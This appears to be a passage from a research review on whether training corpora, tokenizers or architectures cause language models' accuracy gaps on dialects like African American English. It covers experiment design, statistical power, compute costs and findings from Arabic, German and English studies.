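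Continued pretraining on standard text can itself raise a model's dialect scores. In *Different Perturbations, Different Mechanisms*, Srivastava and Chiang (2026) continued the pretraining of Llama 2 7B on mostly standard German, Italian and Arabic web pages, and its scores on dialect tests rose by an average of 2.8 points over nine tasks. When they randomly changed letters in some of the words, the average gain was 4.3 points. If they had compared this second model only with the original Llama, they would have attributed all 4.3 points to the letter changes, although unaltered text produced about two-thirds of that gain.

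Their method also suggests a fourth corpus for the grid, made of standard English with random typos. Srivastava and Chiang found that such noise splits words into about as many tokens as real dialect does. In German, standard text took 1.78 tokens per word, dialect 1.88, and text with a letter changed in a quarter of the words 1.96. If random typos reduced the gap as much as dialect-rich text did, the models would have needed practice with unfamiliar strings in general, and the dialect's grammar would matter less.

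To measure the tokenizer's effect, the researchers would first train one tokenizer on equal samples of all the corpora and use it for every subword model, so that the corpus can affect the gap only through pretraining. They would then train a separate tokenizer on each corpus, with the same vocabulary size, and repeat the subword runs. If the dialect-rich corpus narrows the gap further with its own tokenizer, the extra reduction measures tokenizer fit. The vocabulary size must stay constant because changing it changes the size of the model. RoBERTa's increase from 30,000 to 50,000 tokens added about 15 million parameters to the base version.

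Fine-tuning could confound all of these comparisons, since a model may learn to depend on standard wording at that stage. Srivastava and Chiang reduced this risk by freezing their language models and training only a simple classifier on the internal representations. Testing models both frozen and fine-tuned would show how much fine-tuning adds to the gap. Each architecture also needs the same effort in choosing settings, because Antoun and colleagues found that their ModernBERT models, unlike the others they tested, sometimes failed to converge in fine-tuning.

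### Calculating the effects

The table below uses invented gaps, in points, to illustrate the arithmetic.

| Invented example | Edited standard corpus | Dialect-rich corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Subword model | 8 | 3 |
| Character model | 6 | 2 |

Write $G_{a,c}$ for the dialect gap of architecture $a$ trained on corpus $c$. The corpus effect is the reduction in the gap from changing the corpus, averaged over the two architectures:

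$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[(G_{\text{sub,std}} - G_{\text{sub,dia}}) + (G_{\text{char,std}} - G_{\text{char,dia}})\right] = \tfrac{1}{2}(5 + 4) = 4.5$$

The architecture effect is the reduction from changing the architecture, averaged over the two corpora:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[(G_{\text{sub,std}} - G_{\text{char,std}}) + (G_{\text{sub,dia}} - G_{\text{char,dia}})\right] = \tfrac{1}{2}(2 + 1) = 1.5$$

The interaction is the difference between the corpus effects for the two architectures:

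$$(G_{\text{sub,std}} - G_{\text{sub,dia}}) - (G_{\text{char,std}} - G_{\text{char,dia}}) = 5 - 4 = 1$$

In this example, dialect-rich text reduces the subword model's gap by one point more than the character model's. Equivalently, reading characters instead of subwords narrows the gap by 2 points when the corpus is standard and by 1 point when it is rich in dialect. One plausible reason is that a model trained on more dialect learns to cope with awkward splits, so it benefits less from avoiding them.

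The dialect-rich corpus removes 5 points of the subword model's 8-point gap (63%) and 4 points of the character model's 6-point gap (67%). The subword model benefits more in points, but the character model benefits more in proportion to its gap. Because the direction of the interaction depends on the scale, researchers should choose the scale before they see the results.

An interaction also means that each cause's share of the gap depends on which one is changed first. Going from the worst cell (8) to the best (2) removes 6 points. If the corpus changes first, the corpus accounts for 5 points and the architecture for 1. If the architecture changes first, the architecture accounts for 2 points and the corpus for 4. The effects of 4.5 for the corpus and 1.5 for the architecture are averages over the two orders.

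The informal standard corpus would add a column to the table. Suppose the subword model's gap on that corpus is 6, another invented figure. Then 2 points of its 5-point corpus effect come from register and 3 from dialect. Without the extra column, all 5 points would have looked like an effect of dialect.

### Rewriting part of one corpus

Even careful sampling leaves some differences in topic and style between the corpora. A variant of the experiment removes most of them by starting from one corpus and using rules to rewrite a chosen share of its documents into dialect. The original and rewritten corpora then contain the same stories, facts and registers, so any difference in the gap must come from the rewriting.

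Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) did something similar in *The MultiBERTs*, a study of how BERT varies between training runs. They trained 25 BERT models on ordinary text and 25 on text in which a program had randomly swapped male and female pronouns. They then measured how closely the models' handling of pronouns followed the real proportions of men and women in different occupations. Changing this small part of the corpus lowered the correlation from 0.42 to 0.19, while accuracy stayed at about 62%.

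Generating dialect by rule is harder than swapping pronouns, and if the same program generates both the training and test text, a model could improve by learning the program's patterns, as in Han's Korean experiment. The test pairs must therefore come from speakers.

Rewriting also makes it easy to vary the amount of dialect. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, varied the amount of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for offensive posts. They trained one-billion-parameter next-word models on C4 and added 4chan text to make up 0% to 25% of the corpus, in steps of five percentage points, with two seeds at each level. The models got steadily better at detecting toxic text as the share rose, while general ability improved with a moderate amount.

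Li and colleagues kept the amount of C4 text constant so that a loss of clean text couldn't explain any harm. As a result, the total grew from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens, so some of the benefit could come from the extra text. Rewriting text avoids this problem because the number of documents stays the same.

AAE shares of 0%, 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 50% would cover both the range found in practice and the levels a developer might reach deliberately. The corpora that Deas and colleagues audited contain between 0.0009% and 0.18% AAE, so equal steps of five percentage points would skip that whole range. If the gap shrinks mainly between 0.01% and 1%, modest changes to a corpus could help. If it shrinks only above 10%, looser quality filters would make almost no difference, because they couldn't supply that much dialect.

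A second sweep on a corpus ten times the size would show whether the share or the amount of dialect text matters more. One percent of a billion tokens and 0.1% of ten billion are both ten million tokens. Similar gaps in those two conditions would suggest that the amount matters more, while similar gaps at equal shares would suggest that the share does. The larger corpus also contains more standard text, which might help by itself, so the comparison needs 0% models at both sizes as baselines.

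### Seeds and test pairs

Two models trained on the same corpus with different seeds will have slightly different dialect gaps. Sellam and colleagues found that changing only the seed could shift BERT's accuracy by nearly 20 points on examples designed to defeat the shortcuts that MNLI models learn. On ordinary MNLI items, two fine-tuned versions of the same pretrained model agreed 93.6% of the time, while two separately pretrained models agreed 90.1% of the time. Repeating only the fine-tuning takes far less compute, but it therefore misses some of the variation.

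Scores on dialect tests probably vary more between training runs than scores on ordinary tests, because dialect tests also differ from the fine-tuning data. In Srivastava and Chiang's experiment, the standard deviation of the average dialect score over three seeds ranged from 0.1 to 2.3 points, depending on the task and training method. The gap between the standard and dialect scores may vary less than the dialect score alone, since a run that does well on one version of a test will often do well on the other.

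The limited number of test items is another source of chance. The uncertainty of a corpus effect within one architecture combines the two:

$$\text{SE}^2 = \frac{v}{n} + \frac{2\tau^2}{s}$$

SE is the standard error, $n$ the number of test pairs, $s$ the number of seeds in each cell, and $\tau$ the standard deviation of the gap from run to run. For each pair, a model's score on the standard version minus its score on the dialect version gives a difference, and $v$ is the variance over all pairs of one model's difference minus the other's. At the usual 5% significance level, an experiment has at least an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 2.8 SE or more.

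*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) applies the same rule and calculates that an ordinary comparison of two models needs 969 questions to detect a 3-point difference. The number grows with the square of the precision, so detecting a 1-point difference takes nine times as many, or about 8,700. For individual GLUE tests, *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) estimates that the smallest detectable difference is 0.67 points for MNLI, which has 9,796 items, and 1.02 points for SST-2, which has 1,821. These figures account for variation between items but not between pretraining runs.

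The next table shows how many seeds each cell needs to detect a 1-point corpus effect in one architecture. It assumes that $v$ is 0.1, as it would be if the standard score minus the dialect score differed by 1 between the two models on a tenth of the pairs and was the same on the rest.

| Test pairs | Runs vary by 0.25 points | Runs vary by 0.5 points | Runs vary by 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5 | 19 | 73 |
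| 20,000 | 2 | 7 | 26 |
| 50,000 | 2 | 5 | 19 |

The smallest numbers are too low because the calculation treats $\tau$ as known, and two runs give only a rough estimate of it. A study would be safer with at least five seeds per cell.

MNLI, QNLI, SST-2 and RTE together have about 20,000 test items, so a rule-based program could produce enough pairs. Pairs written by dialect speakers are much scarcer. ReDial has about 1,200, so the smallest detectable effect is about 2.6 points no matter how many models the researchers train. With those pairs, detecting a 3-point effect would take two seeds per cell if runs vary by half a point and seven if they vary by a full point. Current test sets therefore can't detect a 1-point effect on dialect written by people.

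Averaging the corpus effect over two architectures uses twice as many runs, so variation between seeds adds half as much variance as in the formula above. The interaction is a difference between two differences, so seed variation adds twice as much variance as in the formula. If runs have a standard deviation of half a point and each cell has five seeds, seed variation alone gives a 95% interval of about ±0.4 points for the average corpus effect and ±0.9 for the interaction, so the invented 1-point interaction would barely be detectable.

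To extend the bootstrap from the test of RoBERTa's gap to several seeds, the researchers would resample the models as well as the test items, as Sellam and colleagues do. They would draw seeds separately for each cell but use the same test pairs for all cells.

Ignoring chance variation from either the random seeds or the test items can make a result look more certain than it is. Sellam and colleagues compared BERT models trained from scratch on pronoun-swapped text with models that only had extra training on it. The difference in bias was not significant when they resampled both seeds and test items (p = 0.13), but it appeared highly significant when they resampled only the seeds (p = 0.005).

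Training can also go wrong in an individual run. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained next-word models of five sizes with ten seeds each. Performance was mostly consistent, but two of the 50 runs, both at the largest size, were outliers with sudden spikes in their loss. With three seeds in a cell, one such run could determine the result, so the experiment needs a rule, fixed in advance, for excluding runs based on their loss, without looking at the dialect scores.

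Chat models often answer differently each time, which adds another source of random variation. *evalci* (2026) notes that standard errors that account for repeated answers to the same question can be more than three times as large as those researchers usually report.

### Reading the results

The strongest evidence that the corpus causes the gap would be a smaller gap with the dialect-rich corpus than with the informal standard one in both architectures, with a shared tokenizer and unchanged standard scores. The case would be stronger if the gap also shrank steadily as the rewritten share rose. Neither the tokenizer nor the register could explain this pattern, because both are the same in those comparisons.

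If the gap shrinks only when each corpus has its own tokenizer, the shortage of dialect text harms the model through the tokenizer's vocabulary, and developers might fix much of the problem without collecting large amounts of new text. If a character model has a smaller gap than the subword model on every corpus, that would suggest the cause is the architecture or the unit of input. Testing another subword architecture would help to separate those two causes.

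If changing the corpus doesn't change the gap, researchers can compare the models' loss on held-out dialect text, but only between models with the same tokenizer. If training on dialect-rich text lowers that loss, the models have learned to predict the dialect, but either the fine-tuning data or the test prevents this from improving their answers. If the loss doesn't fall, the corpus may have contained too little dialect to learn from, or the model may have been too small.

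The experiment would be inconclusive if the gap shrank because the standard score fell, as happened with the further-trained Qwen model in Painter and colleagues' study, or if a gain appeared only on test sentences from the program that generated the training text. A corpus effect that isn't statistically significant would also be inconclusive if its interval ran from −2 to 3 points, but an interval from −0.5 to 0.5 would be good evidence that the true effect is less than a point.

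### What it would cost

The best available compute figure for a RoBERTa-type run comes from Antoun and colleagues. Their French model of this type took about 2,100 hours on an Nvidia H100 graphics processor to process a trillion tokens, or 2.1 hours per billion. The table applies this rate to three training lengths and to a grid of 30 runs, with five seeds for each of six cells. The price of $2.50 per processor-hour is an assumption.

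| Length of each run | Tokens processed | H100-hours per run | H100-hours for 30 runs | Cost of 30 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT's original 1 million steps | 0.13 trillion | 275 | 8,300 | $21,000 |
| RoBERTa's 100,000-step version | 0.4 trillion | 880 | 26,000 | $66,000 |
| RoBERTa's full 500,000 steps | 2.1 trillion | 4,400 | 132,000 | $330,000 |

These estimates may be low. Scaling down the compute for Liu and colleagues' large model by parameter count gives about 8,700 GPU-hours for a 100,000-step base run on 2019 hardware. That agrees with the table only if an H100 is about ten times as fast as the 2019 hardware.

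The second architecture could take much longer to train than the first. The DeBERTaV3-type model took 2,700 hours for 275 billion tokens, almost five times as long per token as the RoBERTa type. Using it for half of the 30 shortest runs would raise the total for all 30 from 8,300 hours to about 23,000. A character model may also take longer to train, because the same text contains several times as many characters as tokens.

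Testing also takes compute. Sellam and colleagues used about 208 processor-hours per pretrained model for fine-tuning, including the search for good settings and five repetitions of each task. At that rate, 30 models would take more than 6,000 processor-hours, though the figure comes from older hardware.

The supply of dialect text limits the experiment more than money does. The text in C4 that the classifier labelled AAE comes to about 120 million tokens, assuming documents of average length and before correcting for false positives. BERT was trained on 16 gigabytes of text, or roughly 4 billion tokens. Dunn had a billion words for each region and still judged that there was too little data for varieties such as African English to train a model that represents words in context. A grid built only from human-written text would therefore need small corpora and probably small models, and its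 effects might not hold at RoBERTa's scale. The rewritten corpus, by contrast, can be as large as the researchers can afford.

A pilot could settle the number of seeds before the main experiment. Training two seeds in each of the six cells, at BERT's original length, would take about 3,300 H100-hours at the RoBERTa rate. Pooling the differences between the paired runs would give a first estimate of $\tau$, and the table of seeds would then show whether five per cell is enough.

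## Changing the tokenizer or architecture while the corpus stays fixed

No study seems to have tested every combination of corpus and architecture for English dialects, but several studies have changed how a model reads text while keeping the training text the same. In current English models, bypassing the tokenizer's splits hardly affects the accuracy gap between dialects, but the one study to try this did so only on models that were already trained. In German, a model trained to read text as images did much better than BERT on several dialect tests, although both were trained on the same corpus.

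### Reading one character at a time

Newer tokenizers have not removed the differences in token counts between dialects, such as AAE's extra 0.07 tokens per word. Yang counted tokens in Multi-VALUE's rewritten texts with seven tokenizers, from BERT's to GPT-5's, and the order of the dialects was the same with all seven.

To test whether the splits cause wrong answers, Yang gave nine chat models the ReDial problems as single-character tokens. The models were from the Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families and had 1 to 12 billion parameters. Their vocabularies already include single characters, so Yang did not have to modify the models. "Building" and "buildin'" each become eight tokens this way, so the dialect spelling no longer takes more tokens.

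The accuracy gap between standard English and AAE widened in five models and narrowed in four, and the overall change was not statistically significant. With 1,200 problems per model, the test could have missed a change of about a point. Yang also measured each model's uncertainty about the next token in the problem text. With either kind of splitting, the models were more uncertain on the AAE version in 93% of pairs.

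The paper's introduction reports that reading characters narrowed this difference in uncertainty, but its detailed results show no systematic narrowing. Both passages report that accuracy barely changed.

The character test rules out only a simple version of the tokenizer explanation, in which a model would answer correctly if the prompt were split better. All nine models had learned from subwords. If awkward splits kept them from learning much about "buildin'" during pretraining, spelling the word out later would not supply that knowledge. A model trained on characters from the start might have a smaller gap, but Yang trained no models and so could not test this.

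Yang also trained a simple classifier to predict, from a model's internal state just before the answer, whether a problem was in AAE or standard English. The classifier was right at least 99% of the time with normal tokens and at least 86% with characters. This is weak evidence of a disadvantage, because a model could handle both dialects equally well and still represent them differently.

### Loss and gradients on matched texts

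If the gap is in the learned parameters, it should also appear in models that have had no chat training. Yang tested nine such base models on ReDial and found that their loss averaged 0.56 higher per token on the AAE versions, or about 1.75 times the perplexity. The models may have memorized some of ReDial's standard problems in training, which could explain part of this difference. But the AAE tweets also had nearly three times the perplexity of their standard rewrites, which are less likely to have been in the training text.

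Perplexity matches the accuracy results better than token counts do. On Multi-VALUE's rewritten passages, Yang found the highest perplexity for Singapore English, 4.9 times that of the standard text, followed by Indian English (4.0), AAE (3.1), Appalachian English (2.1) and Chicano English (1.5). RoBERTa's accuracy losses in the question-answering test had the same order. The shared order doesn't prove that poor prediction causes wrong answers, because changing more words per sentence could raise both perplexity and errors.

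Yang's most surprising claim is about how models would learn from dialect text. The gradient of a text is a list of numbers, one per parameter, showing how the loss on that text would change if the parameter increased slightly. Training moves the parameters in the opposite direction. If $g_1$ and $g_2$ are the gradients of two texts, a small training step of size $\eta$ on the first text changes the loss on the second by about

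$$\Delta L_2 \approx -\eta\, g_1 \cdot g_2$$

A positive product therefore means that learning from one text also helps with the other. Yang compared gradients by their cosine similarity, which is this product divided by the lengths of the two gradients. The table gives the average similarity between a standard ReDial problem and other texts.

| Compared with a standard problem | Gradient similarity |
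|---|---|
| An unrelated standard problem | 0.57 |
| The same problem with 5% of characters replaced | 0.50 |
| The same problem with 5% extra characters | 0.47 |
| The same problem with 15% of characters dropped | 0.36 |
| The same problem in AAE | 0.35 |
| The same problem with random capitals | 0.34 |
| The same problem with alternating capitals | 0.29 |

Yang concludes that AAE is harder for models to learn from than unrelated standard text. But ReDial's planning questions repeat the same sentence about ordering constraints, and its programming tasks all ask for a function with the same name. Unrelated problems may have similar gradients because they share this format and style, which the AAE versions partly replace.

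The rows for noisy text support this explanation. A problem with alternating capitals contains the same words as the original, yet its gradient is less similar to the original's than an unrelated problem's gradient is. The measure evidently depends more on how a text looks than on its content. A better baseline would pair each standard problem with the AAE version of a different problem, so that both comparisons crossed dialects. If the matching AAE version still scored higher, the model would be learning something from the shared content.

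A low similarity also doesn't mean that a text is hard to learn from. Text that teaches a model something new should produce a different gradient from text similar to what it already knows. Since the similarity of 0.35 is positive, a small training step on the standard version would generally lower the loss on the AAE version too.

### Dialect compared with noise

AAE reduced accuracy on ReDial by 3.09 points, while character noise and translation into other languages reduced it by between 0.04 and 1.23 points. Noise breaks words up much more than AAE spelling does. Dropping 15% of characters alters more than half of all five-letter words. If unfamiliar token splits were the main cause of wrong answers, noise should have reduced accuracy at least as much as AAE did.

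The translation result is also hard to explain by scarce training text alone. The models have presumably seen far less Khmer and Yoruba, two of Yang's six languages, than English. The AAE versions may state some tasks less explicitly than the originals, which a faithful translation would not do. Or the smaller models may have been guessing on many questions, in which case their accuracy could not fall much further.

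Yang averaged each model's internal representation over a whole text and compared the result with the average for the standard version. At the final layer, dialect texts were closer to their standard versions than 10 of the 11 kinds of noisy or translated text were. But this average can hide a single misread word that changes the answer.

### Reward models

After pretraining, chatbot developers often use a reward model, which scores answers, to train the chatbot toward answers that people prefer. Yang tested ten reward models by pairing the same correct answer with the standard English and AAE versions of a ReDial problem. Eight scored the two pairings significantly differently, with five favoring the standard English version and three the AAE version. Answers to programming problems scored higher when the problem was in standard English, and answers to logic and planning problems scored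 higher when it was in AAE.

In another test, the reward models scored single tokens as answers to a question about the greatest thing ever. Tokens found only in dialect text, such as "wanna" and "lil", scored higher on average than tokens found only in standard text, such as "Calculate".

Neither test shows that preference training pushes a chatbot away from AAE. Preference training mainly uses the reward model's scores to compare different answers to the same prompt, so a constant penalty for AAE prompts would largely cancel out. A more relevant test would score an AAE answer and a Standard English answer to the same prompt.

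### Different inputs, same training text

Two studies trained models from scratch on the same text with different kinds of input. The larger, *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025), trained 14 next-word models of about a billion parameters each. The models had the same architecture, starting parameters and mixture of English, Chinese, Farsi, Italian and Turkish text, but each used a different existing tokenizer, and one read bytes.

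The researchers then asked the models simple questions containing spelling mistakes, typos, unusual formatting and other changes. On English questions with spelling or grammar mistakes, the byte model lost 4% of its accuracy and the model with GPT-2's tokenizer, the type RoBERTa uses, lost 7%. On those with typos and similar noise, both lost 14%. The models' average losses over all the tests ranged from 17% to 27%. The byte model lost 22% and the model with GPT-2's tokenizer lost 25%. The best result came from TokenMonster, a tokenizer with only 32,000 tokens that tends to split a word the same way wherever it appears.

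Tokenizers therefore matter for unusual spellings, but models that read bytes instead of tokens are not always better. The main results include no separate score for dialects, so they are only indirect evidence about spellings such as "talmbout".

The study also shows that models trained on the same corpus may be trained on different amounts of text. Each model processed 100 billion tokens, which was 100 gigabytes of text for the byte model and 264 gigabytes for the one with GPT-2's tokenizer. As a check, Altıntaş and colleagues trained four models on equal amounts of text and found similar patterns of robustness. A study of dialect would need the same check, because how often a rare construction appears in training depends on the amount of text.

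*Evaluating Pixel Language Models on Non-Standardized Languages* (Muñoz-Ortiz, Blaschke and Plank, 2024) tested models on German dialects. It compared BERT with a model of similar size that turns text into an image and learns to fill in missing patches. Both models learned from the same German corpus. The researchers then fine-tuned both on standard German requests to recognise what a user wants.

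On standard German, BERT scored 98.2% and the image model 97.0%. On Swiss German, BERT scored 62.4% and the image model 83.8%. The dialect gap was 35.8 points for BERT and 13.2 for the image model. Both models were pretrained on the same corpus, so the difference between the gaps must come from the design, the input or the training method, or from chance variation between pretraining runs, since each model was pretrained only once.

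The image model's advantage over BERT depended on the task and the fine-tuning data. In part-of-speech tagging of Swiss German, the image model scored 62.1% and BERT 54.2% after fine-tuning on one standard German collection, but after fine-tuning on another, the image model scored 63.4% and BERT 63.1%. BERT was usually better at classifying texts by topic.

Swiss German also suits a model that reads text as images. The Bernese form of "Herzlich willkommen" (a warm welcome) is "Härzlech wiukomme", which looks similar but splits into very different tokens. Indian and Singapore English mostly use standard spellings and differ in grammar and vocabulary, so an image model would probably help less with a phrase like "yesterday only".

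### Character models on dialect spelling

Most other tests of character models on dialects compare models that were also trained on different text. *Modular Adaptation of Multilingual Encoders to Written Swiss German Dialect* (Vamvas, Aepli and Sennrich, 2024) compared CANINE, which reads characters, with XLM-R, a subword model. Both were trained on about 100 languages, including standard German but not Swiss German.

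CANINE found the Bernese translation of a standard German sentence among 1,997 candidates 92.8% of the time, and XLM-R did so 60.6% of the time. But a simple formula that counts shared letter sequences succeeded 90.9% of the time, so CANINE may have been matching spellings more than meanings. CANINE scored lower than XLM-R at tagging words by part of speech (46.7% against 52.6%).

After further pretraining on Swiss German, XLM-R reached 91.1% on the translation task, about 5 points below CANINE, and beat CANINE by 26 points on tagging. A subword model may therefore overcome much of its disadvantage with spelling after enough training on dialect text. Vamvas and colleagues caution that the two models also differed in size and original training data.

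*Can Character-based Language Models Improve Downstream Task Performance* (Riabi, Sagot and Seddah, 2021) tested a character-based version of BERT on North African Arabic written in Latin letters, which has no fixed spelling. The model was trained on only 99,000 sentences of this text but did nearly as well as much larger models at tagging and parsing. The study changed both the unit of input and the training text, but the result suggests that a character model can make good use of a small amount of dialect text.

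*Charformer* (2021) reports that character-level models did better than a subword T5 on two sets of non-standard English posts. In *Examining Language Modeling Assumptions Using an Annotated Literary Dialect Corpus* (2024), CANINE separated real dialect spellings from artificial ones in English literary text more distinctly than token-based models did. Character input has also become more practical. *Toppling the Hierarchy in Byte-level Language Modeling* (2026) describes recent byte- and character-level models as keeping up with subword models on common benchmarks. None of these studies measures the dialect gap on parallel pairs.

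### Missing data or an unsuitable tokenizer

Another way to separate the two causes is to give one model increasing amounts of altered text and see when it stops improving. Srivastava and Chiang (2024), in *We're Calling an Intervention*, changed Wikipedia sentences in nine ways, trained BERT further on each kind of altered text and asked it to fill in missing words. The table gives the percentage of missing tokens BERT got right in 931 test sentences for seven of the nine changes.

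| Change | Example | No training | 264 sentences | 2,641 sentences | 26,415 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap similar consonants | boots → poodz | 2.6 | 3.4 | 15.3 | 18.8 |
| Shift every letter by one | boots → cpput | 2.3 | 5.6 | 8.7 | 9.5 |
| Split words into letters | boots → b, o, o, t, s | 5.4 | 12.2 | 16.1 | 26.5 |
| Drop grammatical endings | boots → boot | 1.5 | 32.3 | 28.9 | 37.6 |
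| Exchange prefixes and suffixes | nonsense → absense | 0.1 | 0.3 | 14.5 | 35.7 |
| Use a narrower word | boot → buskin | 0.1 | 2.0 | 9.5 | 29.6 |
| Use the opposite word | hot → cold | 0.2 | 2.6 | 19.1 | 29.6 |

BERT scored 58.8% on unaltered text before any further training. Increasing the training data from 2,641 to 26,415 sentences added only 3.5 points for swapped consonants and 0.8 for shifted letters. It added about 20 points for narrower words and for exchanged prefixes and suffixes, and 10.5 points for opposites.

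Every row used the same model and tokenizer, so the contrast suggests that the changes pose different obstacles. To handle "cold" in place of "hot", BERT has to learn new contexts for a word it already knows, and more examples teach it those contexts. The tokenizer splits "poodz" into "p", "ood" and "z". These tokens don't show that the word differs from "boots" by three related consonants, so BERT has to learn the connection largely word by word, and more examples help slowly. The same reasoning could apply to a real dialect. If scores kept rising with more dialect text, the main problem would be missing data. If they levelled off well below the Standard English score, the tokenizer or architecture would be a more likely cause.

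However, the experiment doesn't completely separate the causes. BERT kept improving on words split into letters, so bad splits alone don't prevent learning. The largest training set held only about half a million words, far less than even a small pretraining corpus, so scores that level off at that size may rise with more data. Srivastava and Chiang also updated only the parts of BERT that relate tokens to one another and froze everything else, including the vectors that represent each token. A model that could change those vectors might learn new spellings better. Each score comes from a single training run.

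Of these changes, dropped endings are the closest to dialect grammar, since AAE speakers can say "she walk" for "she walks". BERT reached 32.3% after only 264 sentences, which suggests that a regular grammatical change can be easy to learn. But the experiment didn't change word order or remove whole words, so it doesn't cover dropped copulas or habitual "be". Real AAE text also departs from standard spelling far less than the consonant-swapped text does.

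Srivastava and Chiang also ran the experiment with only half of the training sentences altered. Average scores were about 4 points lower, and the researchers conclude that mixing in standard text gives no advantage. But BERT also saw half as many altered sentences, which could explain the drop.

### BERT, RoBERTa and sixteen detectors

Comparing finished models on the same dialect test takes much less compute than training new ones, but the results are easy to misread. *DIA-HARM* (Lucas, Murtagh and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 false-news detectors on text that Multi-VALUE had rewritten into 50 dialects. The table gives the seven transformer encoders' F1 scores on the dialect text when fine-tuned on standard English and when fine-tuned on dialect text.

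| Detector | Pretraining text | Fine-tuned on standard English | Fine-tuned on dialects |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Large | English | 97.2 | 96.9 |
| CT-BERT | English, including tweets about COVID | 97.2 | 97.1 |
| mDeBERTa | Multilingual | 97.0 | 97.0 |
| mBERT | Multilingual | 96.1 | 95.9 |
| DeBERTa-Large | English | 95.1 | 96.2 |
| RoBERTa-Large | English | 87.3 | 97.1 |
| XLM-R | Multilingual | 83.3 | 85.4 |

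Lucas and colleagues conclude that multilingual pretraining makes detectors more robust to dialect, but their table shows no multilingual advantage. Their abstract supports the conclusion by describing XLM-R as monolingual, although it was trained on 100 languages and their tables mark it as multilingual. When XLM-R is grouped correctly, the two highest scores belong to English-only models and the lowest to a multilingual one.

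The gap of almost 10 points between BERT and RoBERTa is also hard to attribute to pretraining. On dialect versions of human-written news, RoBERTa scored 96.3 and BERT 96.6. On AI-written news, RoBERTa scored 99.5 and BERT 99.2. RoBERTa did poorly only on a third test, which mixed the two kinds of news. If 87.3 is its average over the three tests, it scored about 66 on the mixture. Fine-tuning on dialects raised the average to 97.1 with the same pretraining corpus and tokenizer, which suggests that the low score came from something RoBERTa learned from the mixed standard English examples.

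Fine-tuning XLM-R seems to have sometimes failed altogether. The model averaged 39.8 when it was fine-tuned on one dialect at a time and tested on the others. A detector that gives every text the same label would score about 33 if half the texts were false.

On news written by people, six of the seven encoders scored 1.4 to 1.5 points lower on dialect than on standard English. CT-BERT scored 11.4 points higher, which the researchers attributed to a mismatch between COVID tweets and news articles. The six had different pretraining text and tokenizers, so their nearly identical losses probably come from something they shared, such as the fine-tuning data or the rewriting program. The program is a real concern because only about 20% of its changes to human-written text matched documented dialect features in the study's own quality check.

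The study also compares architectures by testing these encoders against six next-word models, including Mistral-7B, whose best score was 78.3. But it fine-tuned the encoders on thousands of labelled examples and gave the next-word models only instructions, so the 18-point difference is weak evidence of which design handles dialect better.

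## Pretraining from scratch on dialect-rich text

The most direct way to test whether the corpus causes the dialect gap is to train the same model from scratch on different text. Studies in Arabic and Basque have done this, and neither found much benefit on dialect. Adding dialect text to a standard Arabic corpus raised the average score on dialect tests by 0.2 points. In the largest Basque model, a similar addition raised scores by 0.6 points on tests that mix dialect with social media and historical text. A short literature search found no comparable pair of English models, so the English evidence is indirect.

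### One BERT design, four Arabic corpora

Newspapers, schools and governments across the Arab world use Modern Standard Arabic, while people speak regional dialects such as Egyptian or Gulf Arabic and write them mostly online. These dialects have no official spelling, and they differ from Modern Standard Arabic far more than African American English differs from standard English. A shortage of dialect text should therefore matter more for Arabic than for English.

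In *The Interplay of Variant, Size, and Task Type*, Inoue, Alhafni and colleagues (2021) trained a family of models called CAMeLBERT, all with BERT's architecture. They trained one on 107 gigabytes of standard Arabic (news, Wikipedia and web pages), one on 54 gigabytes of dialect (including phone-call transcripts, online comments, tweets and song lyrics), one on 6 gigabytes of classical Arabic, and one on all three corpora together. They used the same tokenizer, built from all the text, for every model and trained each for a million steps. This is the closest thing to a controlled test of the corpus's effect, though it covers only one architecture.

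Inoue and colleagues also trained four models on smaller samples of the standard corpus, from a half to a sixteenth of its size. The half-size sample is 54 gigabytes, the same as the dialect corpus, so readers can use the published scores to compare models trained on equal amounts of standard and dialect text, a comparison the paper doesn't make.

They fine-tuned each model on 12 datasets and classed five as dialect, six as standard and one as classical. The table gives accuracy for the two tagging tests and F1 scores for the rest.

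| Test | Standard, 107 GB | Standard, 54 GB | Dialect, 54 GB | Mixed, 167 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag parts of speech, Egyptian (ARZTB) | 93.6 | 93.6 | 92.7 | 93.6 |
| Tag parts of speech, Gulf (Gumar) | 97.9 | 97.9 | 97.9 | 98.1 |
| Name the variety, 26 choices (MADAR-26) | 62.6 | 62.0 | 61.8 | 62.9 |
| Name the variety, 6 choices (MADAR-6) | 91.9 | 91.8 | 92.2 | 92.5 |
| Name the writer's country, 21 choices (NADI) | 24.9 | 24.6 | 20.1 | 24.7 |
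| Average of the five dialect tests | 74.2 | 74.0 | 72.9 | 74.4 |
| Average of the six standard tests | 83.4 | 83.0 | 80.1 | 82.1 |
| Classical test (poetic metre) | 79.7 | 79.9 | 79.6 | 79.8 |

With equal amounts of text, the model trained on dialect scored 72.9 on the dialect tests and the model trained on standard Arabic scored 74.0. Nearly all of the difference comes from NADI. On the other four tests, the two models' averages are within 0.2 points of each other.

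The mixed model's lead over the full standard model on the dialect tests, 74.4 to 74.2, is also too small to mean much. Inoue and colleagues pretrained each model only once, and the standard models' scores on these tests varied between 73.9 and 74.3 as their corpus grew from 6 to 107 gigabytes. The mixed model was also 1.3 points worse on the standard tests. It trained for the same million steps as the others, so it made fewer passes over each text.

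### Why dialect text didn't help

The "standard" corpus probably contains a lot of dialect. Part of it is a general crawl of Arabic web pages. Inoue and colleagues found that only 0.8% to 2.0% of the words in the five dialect tests are missing from it, compared with 0.2% to 2.4% for the dialect corpus. On NADI and the Egyptian tagging test, the standard corpus contains more of the test words than the dialect corpus does.

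Across all 12 datasets, the share of unseen words predicts the scores well, with an average correlation of −0.82. A corpus labeled standard can therefore prepare a model for dialect if it is large and loosely filtered. This limits how far the CAMeLBERT results apply to RoBERTa, because a model trained on edited news and upvoted links may gain more from added dialect.

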